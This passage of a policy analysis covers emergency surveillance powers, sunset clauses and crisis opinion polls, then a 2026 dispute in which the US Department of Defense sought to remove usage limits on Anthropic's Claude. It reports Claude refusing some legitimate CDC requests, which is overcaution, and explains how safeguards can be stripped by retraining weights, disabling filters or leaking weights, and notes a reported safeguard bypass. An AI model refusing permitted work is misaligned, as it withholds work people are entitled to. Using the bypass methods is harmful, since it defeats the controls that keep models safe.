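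V-Dem's data cannot show whether the measures ended, because its *Pandemic Backsliding* dashboard stops in June 2021, when many countries were still fighting outbreaks. Later work is mostly about single countries. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, found studies arguing that the pandemic strengthened executives that were already weakening democracy in El Salvador, Hungary and India, among others, and studies that found it did not deepen democratic decline in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. La Placa (2025), in *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect*, argues that abuses of emergency measures still have effects in three legal systems. All three were in constitutional decline before the pandemic, so one would expect lasting effects there more than elsewhere.

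### How often end dates bring an end

There is no good estimate of how often measures with sunset clauses actually expire. For emergency powers, the closest is the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney's survey of nearly 60 democracies, published in Good Authority as *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020). Over 90 per cent of the countries had put an end date in their pandemic orders, ranging from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom. Virtually all of them had already extended the orders, New Zealand at least seven times.

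Swiney wrote on 1 June 2020, when the first wave was barely over, so the extensions show only that governments renewed their orders while the danger lasted. Several orders ended later. Spain's lapsed three weeks after the article appeared, although the government declared another emergency in October. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's act expired on schedule in March 2022. A fair test would count renewals made after the threat had passed, though the two sides in any dispute would disagree about when that happened.

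End dates are also common in legislation. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that an overwhelming share of the laws the US Congress passes are temporary. Many American states go further and let agencies or boards expire unless the legislature renews them, often after a formal review. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, describe this practice as a key tool for legislatures that face a dominant executive.

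The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* is the most thorough recent test of state sunset laws. It covers 1963 to 2022, compares states that adopted the laws with states that had not, and separates sunsets for agencies, for rules and for reviews led by the executive. Agency sunsets brought the most consistent gains in government efficiency. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* adds that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice, and that otherwise the dates become symbolic. Ryan Quandt, who did the research with a co-author, works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on state policy. Still, the conclusion fits the Patriot Act, whose deadlines produced a real change only once the public knew what Congress was renewing.

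An end date may also make a law easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, suggest that sunsets help lawmakers reach compromises, and they cite earlier research that found bills with sunsets more likely to pass. In the simple model, suppose that a stored tool without a sunset clause has a 0.5 chance of activation in a crisis and a 0.8 chance of staying on each year, which gives 3.5 expected years of use out of 20. Suppose also that the clause raises the chance of activation to 0.7. If it cuts the chance of staying on to 0.5, expected use falls to 2.5 years. If legislators renew out of habit and that chance stays at 0.8, expected use rises to 4.7 years, so a clause meant to limit the tool's use would increase it.

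### What people would give up for health

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of public opinion on this question, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. They added questions to a weekly online survey in 13 countries, which drew about 535,000 responses between March 2020 and January 2021. They also surveyed 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated their agreement with statements, such as one about letting the government access their personal data during the crisis, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who answered 6 or more were counted as willing.

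On average across the countries, 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice civil liberties at the start of the pandemic. The figure was above 80 per cent in China, 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan. In the in-depth survey, the share was 14 percentage points lower among the poorest quarter by income than among the richest. It was 8 points lower among Black Americans than among white Americans, which Alsan and colleagues connect with a long struggle for equal rights. A national majority for a surveillance tool can therefore hide resistance among people who have more reason to fear it.

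Worried people may differ from calm ones in other ways, so Alsan and colleagues looked for changes in worry that had an outside cause. They first used weekly changes in local deaths. An increase in health worries of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, made respondents 10.5 points more willing to give up their own rights and 12.9 points more willing to relax privacy protections. Then, in an experiment outside China, they showed a random half of respondents graphics on exponential spread and overwhelmed hospitals. By that method, the effect on willingness to give up one's own rights was 16 points.

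The in-depth survey also asked respondents how many lives a policy had to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, before they would support it. Without the graphics, the average was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. Extra worry lowered these figures by about 11 and 14. Respondents apparently saw little difference between targeted and mass systems, although most legal safeguards, including those in the AI Act, depend on that difference.

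These are answers to hypothetical questions, but Alsan and colleagues found that they were strongly related to real choices, such as whether to give $1,000 of research money to a privacy charity. Extra worry also made people 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app, but people were asked only whether they wanted to find out more about one, which is a smaller step than using one every day.

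Willingness fell as the first wave receded, and by mid-June 2020 it was down by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly eight percentage points if 77 per cent had said yes before. The link between worry and willingness stayed about the same for the rest of the survey. If that link holds generally, support for a tool should fall as the danger passes, and officials who want to keep using it would have to keep people worried.

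### How long support lasts after an attack

Survey experiments on terrorism give a similar first result. *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism* used eight versions of a story, varying the size of the threat, the invasiveness of the policy and whether the terrorists were domestic or transnational. Participants accepted greater cuts in civil liberties when the threat was greater. But such an experiment lasts minutes, so it cannot measure how support changes after a real attack.

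The London bombings of 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people, took place during a national survey that ran from 31 May to 24 November. In *Wait and see?*, Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021) compared people interviewed before and after the bombings. The survey asked about measures such as tapping phones, compulsory identity cards, detention without trial and torture. In the first week after the bombings, people were much more afraid of another attack, but their support for these measures did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Between 15 July and 6 August, support for cutting privacy and free expression was 18.8 per cent higher than before the bombings, and for the rest of the survey it was 19.6 per cent higher. Support for cutting suspects' rights was 21.0 per cent higher in the first of these periods and 13.6 per cent higher in the second.

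The result for the first week is much less well established than the later rise. It rests on only about 250 answers, and its margin of error is almost as large as the later rise. Support for tapping phones and emails did go up that week by a lenient statistical test, but Epifanio and colleagues think this was probably chance. Their published article, *Wait and See?* (2023), reports "little change" in the first week.

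Epifanio and colleagues think people formed their views from media coverage, which at first described the attack and only later discussed counter-terrorism policy. Prime Minister Tony Blair's speech on new measures on 5 August made no visible difference except among people who had voted Conservative, who became more favourable. If Epifanio and colleagues are right, a legislature that takes a month to debate lifting a ban may face a public more willing to lift it than on the day of the attack, so delay would protect the ban less than the simple model assumes.

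That model assumed that political pressure lasts 60 days on average, so only a tenth of it would remain after 20 weeks, the length of the London survey. Support for cutting privacy had not faded by then, although few interviews took place in the last two months. Support is not the same as pressure on a government, but if pressure lasted a year on average, a tool that takes 97 days to obtain would have a 54 per cent chance of being used within 20 years, up from 18 per cent. The chance for a stored tool is 64 per cent.

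Support seems to fade over the years. A 2008 review of American polls by the National Academies found that tolerance for most surveillance measures fell in the five years after the attacks of September 2001, as people grew less certain that they needed to sacrifice liberties. But Epifanio and colleagues also cite the sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza, who found American support for harsh measures fairly stable, partly because people become more supportive of a measure once it is in place. If that applies to surveillance tools, turning them on helps create the public support that keeps them in use.

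### Why these data miss most activations

Hardly any of the activations in the case histories would stand out in data on declared emergencies. France did not declare an emergency during the 2023 riots, when gendarmes searched for suspects' faces. Israel has been in a formal state of emergency since 1948, so its phone tracing did not need a new one. The United States did declare an emergency in September 2001, but the NSA's programme was authorised by a secret order, which researchers could not have included in their data at the time.

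The surveys, by contrast, record what people would accept, whether or not a government had the tool. Nobody asked respondents about a system that already existed but was banned by law. People might be more willing to allow the use of such a system than to pay for a new one, or they might resent its use after being told it would stay off.

Surveys and cross-country studies of emergency powers do not record what officials could have done but did not do. If a police force has face matching installed and leaves it off during a manhunt, the event does not appear in any dataset.

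### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a register of unused capabilities, compiled before a crisis and checked afterwards. Each entry would name the system, its owner, the forbidden function, the rule that forbids it, the person who could switch it on and how long that would take. Falkirk's cameras would be one entry. At fixed intervals an auditor would check every entry, including those in places that had no crisis, to see whether anyone had used the function, for what purpose and whether they had stopped.

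Researchers need to include places without a crisis because tools also come into use through function creep. Suppose the register holds 200 tools and a crisis reaches 40 of them in a year. Officials activate 8 of those 40 (20 per cent) and 8 of the other 160 (5 per cent). The crisis then accounts for about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of 13 either way. Researchers would learn little from a smaller register. If 30 tools all stayed off in a crisis, the true activation rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Researchers would also learn less from a single pandemic that reached every country at once than from 40 separate crises, since governments copy one another.

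To compare a ban on use with a ban on possession, the auditor would also have to follow agencies that face a similar crisis without the tool, and record how many obtain it and how quickly. This would supply the figure for tools that someone must first build or buy, which is a guess in the simple model.

An audit would face large practical obstacles. Agencies don't always know what they own, as the French forces' unrequested face search showed. An auditor would also need systems that log each function separately, which BriefCam did not do. Security services, which have some of the most important tools, would probably refuse to take part. The AI Act's register of police systems could not replace an audit, because it covers only systems that police intend to use.

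Keeping a register could also change whether officials use the systems on it. Officials who know that an auditor will return may hold back, while the list may remind others of a tool they had forgotten. The auditor could limit this reminder effect by keeping a random part of the register sealed until the follow-up, and could estimate its size by comparing the sealed entries with the rest.

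## Limits set by AI companies and the 2026 dispute over military use of Claude

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Many limits on such models are supplier use limits, which the maker, rather than the law, places on what customers may do. An auditor who wanted to know who could switch on a forbidden function would therefore usually have to ask the maker. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two such limits on its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Department cut the company off. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

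### How a company restricts its model

The simplest limit is a contract term: customers accept a usage policy that lists what they may not do. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the Northern District of California, the federal trial court in San Francisco, the two limits on the Department were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used Claude.

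Trained refusals are harder to lift. During training, a company can reward a model for declining certain requests, which builds the refusal into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic has used this method to stop Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles. AI companies' own employees write most of these documents, as the legal site Lawfare notes.

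Signing a document does not remove a refusal trained into a model. The California court found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model before anyone uses it. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can also train its refusals away, and some models' weights are free to download.

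Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what users type and what the model answers, and can block either. Whoever runs the servers can turn them off for one customer in minutes. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies, had only a monitor that gave each request a risk score. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

Access tiers give different customers different safeguards. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications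 of Fable 5 export*, describes version 5 in the same way. Fable is therefore an unusually clear case of stored capability, because Anthropic has already built and tested the version without the strongest safeguards and can give it to a new customer by approving an application.

| Limit | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The maker, by agreeing to new wording; a customer can also break it | As soon as both sides sign |
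| Trained refusal | The maker, or anyone able to retrain a copy of the weights | The time it takes to train and test a replacement |
| Filter | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes |
| Access tier | The maker, by approving the customer | The time it takes to review an application |

These limits can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its mission. The California court saw no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals to government users as evidence that the Department had reason to worry.

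A government can also cut off access to an AI system. In June 2026 the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid anyone abroad, and foreign nationals inside the United States, to use Fable 5. Anthropic treated the rule as a requirement to shut the model down, according to the blog New Savanna (2026). The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the move legally dubious because it used powers over exports to stop Americans using an American model at home. An executive that can act without a vote in Congress can quickly stop the use of a system as well as start it.

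### Claude in military use before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Department has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, the Department cleared the company for top-secret work. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic relaxed its ordinary rules for these customers. By January 2026 the policy for the Department's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept two prohibitions throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

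In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Department's staff. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December to 4 March.

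On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand policy by ordering the Department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that it must use models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase the D.C. Circuit quoted in an order of 8 April.

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the two sides more suspicious of each other. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns about its technology's role in the operation with Palantir, a defence software contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael later cited an executive's questions about a sensitive operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.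 The California court found it undisputed that, before the Department took any measures, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the use in question.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would bar it from working with the Department or its affiliates and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

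Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Under its first title, the president can require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The president does not have to declare an emergency first. In 2020 the Trump administration used the act to get ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and in 2023 President Biden used another part of it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

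It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order under the act if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold a version of Claude without the two prohibitions. The government could have answered that the company already varied its policy by type of customer. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

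Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the label treated it as a danger. The contradiction is only partial, because an army can depend on a supplier and also doubt that it will deliver, and the dependence makes the doubt more serious. But a department that really feared sabotage would have had little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

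Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as Defense, had six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with the company.

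### War with Iran during the removal period

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after these orders. Several civilian agencies quickly cut off Claude, with the government's personnel office blocking it at once and the Treasury removing it within a week. The Department, however, gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the government was relying in a war on a supplier it had just called a risk to national security. Trump had warned the company to be helpful in the meantime or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

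The US military said it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is more than one every 90 seconds, although many people worked on targets at the same time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

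Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). If a person approved each strike, the use of Claude in Maven fell within Anthropic's limits, which prohibited autonomous killing but not help in choosing targets. Amodei's uncertainty fits the California court's finding that the company could not see how the Department used its model.

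### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the newer one.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
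| Conduct, besides sabotage | To "otherwise subvert" a national security system | To "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban for all agencies, Hegseth's ban for contractors, and the designation | The Department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
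| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Department, 2–1 |

Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent the Department from switching to another supplier.

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the harm each side would suffer while the case went on, without deciding who was right. Anthropic would probably lose money that it could not recover, though the judges noted evidence that the refusal had made it more popular with customers. They gave more weight to the prospect of courts managing how the Department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", but put the case on a fast schedule because Anthropic had raised substantial challenges. The war gave the court a much stronger reason to leave in place an exclusion that it might have suspended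 in peacetime.

In August Lin gave final judgment on a record that she called slim. The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three measures. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not reach, change or shut down a model once it had delivered it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that the Department could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced this distrust to the company's public criticism rather than its limits, since the Department had cleared and praised the company during the two years those limits were in force. She also pointed to an email of 4 March, a day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

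She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, that it had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting, and that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. She added that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. They thought a supplier could "manipulate" a product even with good motives because, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides in training what each new version of Claude will refuse, and the Department needs new versions. The majority therefore concluded that the risk remained even though Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously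 Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

On free speech, the majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for favouring AI regulation. It also held that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the Department's reasons on 19 March, responded to them and lost again on 3 June.

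Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The passages of her dissent that Bot Mutiny quotes show her arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition. She reasoned that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so means deliberate subversion and deception. In her view the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued the opposite, probably because its summary omits a "not".

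The two courts agree on more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition, and Lin was also reviewing much wider measures, including a ban that covered contractors' non-military business. They disagree mainly about why the government acted. Lin saw punishment for speaking out, while the majority saw a customer dropping a supplier over a term the customer considered essential.

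Henderson's argument about the word "manipulate" is stronger than the majority's, at least as to its consequences. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each could meet the definition under the majority's reading. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the majority accepted a "clean break" instead of an inquiry into individual uses, which makes the second condition easy to satisfy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

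On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

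### Law or supplier

The Department's main argument is that elected officials and the law, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander can hardly plan around a call to a vendor during an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

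NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. By this account, it objected to a private company setting any limits on its use of Claude.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes can be grave. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Software can combine scattered data that officials hold lawfully into a detailed picture of a person, and can do so at a scale human analysts could not. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

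Better models would strengthen the worry about surveillance but weaken the case against autonomous weapons. Anthropic would then have to lift its limit on those weapons or find another reason for it.

Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the question of why the parties fought over the "any lawful use" clause, which arguably already excluded both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance is unlawful, and autonomous weapons would at present probably violate international law.

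One answer is that, under the Department's clause, the government's own lawyers would in practice decide what is lawful. Government lawyers approved the NSA's bulk collection of call records, and a court rejected their reading of the law only years later. A contract that names a forbidden use would not change with the government's interpretation. The Department could reply that a company's reading of vague terms such as "mass surveillance" might also shift, and that the company is unelected.

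A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model can do little to enforce limits on that use. If the Department had broken the limits in a classified operation, Anthropic could have learned of it only from a leak, the press or a contractor. The limits worked mainly because officials who wanted a forbidden use had to either breach the contract or ask for a new one. They asked for a new one, and a demand that might have stayed inside the Department became public.

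Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that meeting the demand would have meant creating new Claude models willing to do such work, and that the US Constitution protects a company from having to create them. If new models were needed, agreeing to new contract terms would not have been enough, and the Department would have had to wait for training and testing. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the two limits were purely contractual. But the findings on the contract do not show whether Claude Gov would have carried out such tasks once the contract allowed them.

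### What other AI companies accepted

Hegseth's January directive requires any company that signs a new AI contract with the Department to accept "any lawful use". He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised. OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February to provide AI to the Pentagon, hours after the Pentagon said it would sever ties with Anthropic.

OpenAI and the Department said that they had agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of misrepresenting the issues. His description is hardly neutral, since OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place. The value of a safety layer depends largely on who runs it. A filter on OpenAI's own servers would let the company enforce its limits, an ability Anthropic lacked on Claude Gov, but officials could switch off a filter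 on servers that the Department controls.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In addition, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or face the same label. Industry groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that has watched this dispute may decide not to write a limit into its terms, and outsiders would not know it had considered one.

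### Did the limits hold?

No evidence has emerged that the Department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous strikes. By the definition used for the police cameras, this was a failed attempt at activation by pressuring the supplier. The Department lost or gave up Claude instead of getting it without limits.

The Department's demand for unrestricted use also came before the emergency. It first asked in the autumn of 2025 and made unrestricted use general policy in January, weeks before the war. The war most clearly affected the courts, since the "active military conflict" was central to the April order. A company should expect less legal protection for its limits once fighting has begun.

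Unlike Apple and Google during the pandemic, Anthropic controlled nothing that the government could not replace. The Department had another supplier within hours. A limit that each company sets for itself protects the public only if every capable supplier keeps it. If each of four suppliers independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding out, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.8^4, or 41 per cent. With ten suppliers it would fall to 11 per cent. The true chances are unknown, and they are not independent, because punishing one supplier makes the rest more likely to give in.

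Replacing a model takes longer than signing a contract, however. The 180 days for removing Claude show how deeply the Department had built it into its systems. During that time, officials who wanted to use AI in a way Anthropic prohibited would have had to install and test another model for that purpose. If that model was already running on the same platform, the delay could have been very short.

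Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, but its agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, and most of its customers were outside the Department. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might have gone out of business within the first month.

The quality of Anthropic's models also helped. On 7 April, about a month after the designation, the company announced a programme to defend software against attacks using its new Mythos model. By mid-April its chief executive was discussing cooperation with senior White House officials, and according to press reports the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. A government will accept more conditions from a supplier whose product is clearly the best. That advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, and if a model's weights can be freely downloaded,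 no supplier can later refuse to let a government use it.

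## Where to place limits on frontier AI: use, access or building

Lawmakers and companies can limit a frontier model at four stages: training it, releasing its weights, giving people access to it, and using it. Who can lift a limit depends on the stage, because a government that runs a copy of the model on its own servers can use it without the maker's consent. A separate ban on possession hardly works, since the maker has to hold the weights to run the model. Such a ban would amount to a ban on release if only the maker could hold the weights, or a ban on training if no one could.

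| Limit | What a government would have to do in a crisis | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Issue a decree, pass a law or renegotiate a contract | Hours to about three months |
| Access for vetted users only | Get itself vetted, or order the maker to supply the model | Days to weeks |
| Ban on releasing weights | Get a copy from the maker, or use one that has leaked | Days |
| Limit on training | Lift the limit, take over a large computing cluster, then train and test a model | Probably months |

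The times for use and access come from real cases. No crisis has tested the other two limits, so their times are estimates.

### Limits on use and access

Governments have lifted bans on use quickly when the executive could act alone. Israel did so overnight in March 2020, and President Bush by secret order 23 days after the attacks of September 2001. Bans lasted longer where only a legislature could change them. Politicians in Nice, for example, asked for live face matching after two attacks and did not get it. A supplier's limit on use is easier to escape than a statute, because the customer can change supplier, as the US Department of Defense did within hours of its break with Anthropic.

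Restricted access can keep out criminals and rival states, but the developer's own government is among the first customers to pass the vetting, as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests.

In June 2026 the US government took over the vetting through the export-control directive that led Anthropic to shut Fable down. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the Commerce Department required a licence from 12 June before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos, and that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. The trigger was reportedly a way round the safeguards that exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos without a licence, and on 1 July users abroad regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards.

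Officials closed access within days and reopened it selectively within three weeks, without publishing any criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. A government with that right can give its own contractors access whenever it likes, but it would still need the developer to switch off any safeguards.

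### Released weights cannot be recalled

Unlike the other limits, a limit on release ends with a single breach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection can copy in 13 minutes.

Deleting the weights does not solve the problem either, because nobody can prove to others that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, a developer could extract weights from its own hardware more easily than a thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

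Suppose, using an invented figure, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Over 20 years the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 per cent. Rules on how officials may use the model would not lower that chance, and a sunset clause could not end use of the leaked weights.

A ban on release would restrain the maker's own government much less. The Department of Defense has already used copies of Claude that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down.

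### The argument for stopping before training

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. The plan he wants to keep possible would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power but let people keep running existing models. States would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and let rival states verify these measures.

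He finds 15 developments that could defeat the plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that nobody can trace. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training methods, a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help.

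The first of these, better training methods, also weakens a training limit that is already in force. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the low rate, or about 28 in two years at the high rate. A government would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters.

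Nobody can say in advance when the last chance to act will pass, so Barnett recommends starting early with measures that cost little, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. He is applying the argument for readiness to restraint. That raises a worry about his plan, because a system that lets officials see and approve every large computation would itself be a stored capability, and its operators could extend it to other purposes.

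A government that wanted to break a training limit in a crisis could take over one of the large data centres that companies already own. If the takeover, training and testing took 180 days and political pressure lasted 60 days on average, the simple model from the police cases gives a 5 per cent chance of use over 20 years, compared with 64 per cent for a stored AI model. If the pressure lasted 600 days on average, as it might in a long war, the chance after a 180-day delay rises to 53 per cent. A limit on training therefore protects well against a panic after an attack but much less well against a sustained rivalry between states. Barnett expects a direct conflict between the United States and China to increase the pressure to build while making talks on restraint infeasible.

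### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

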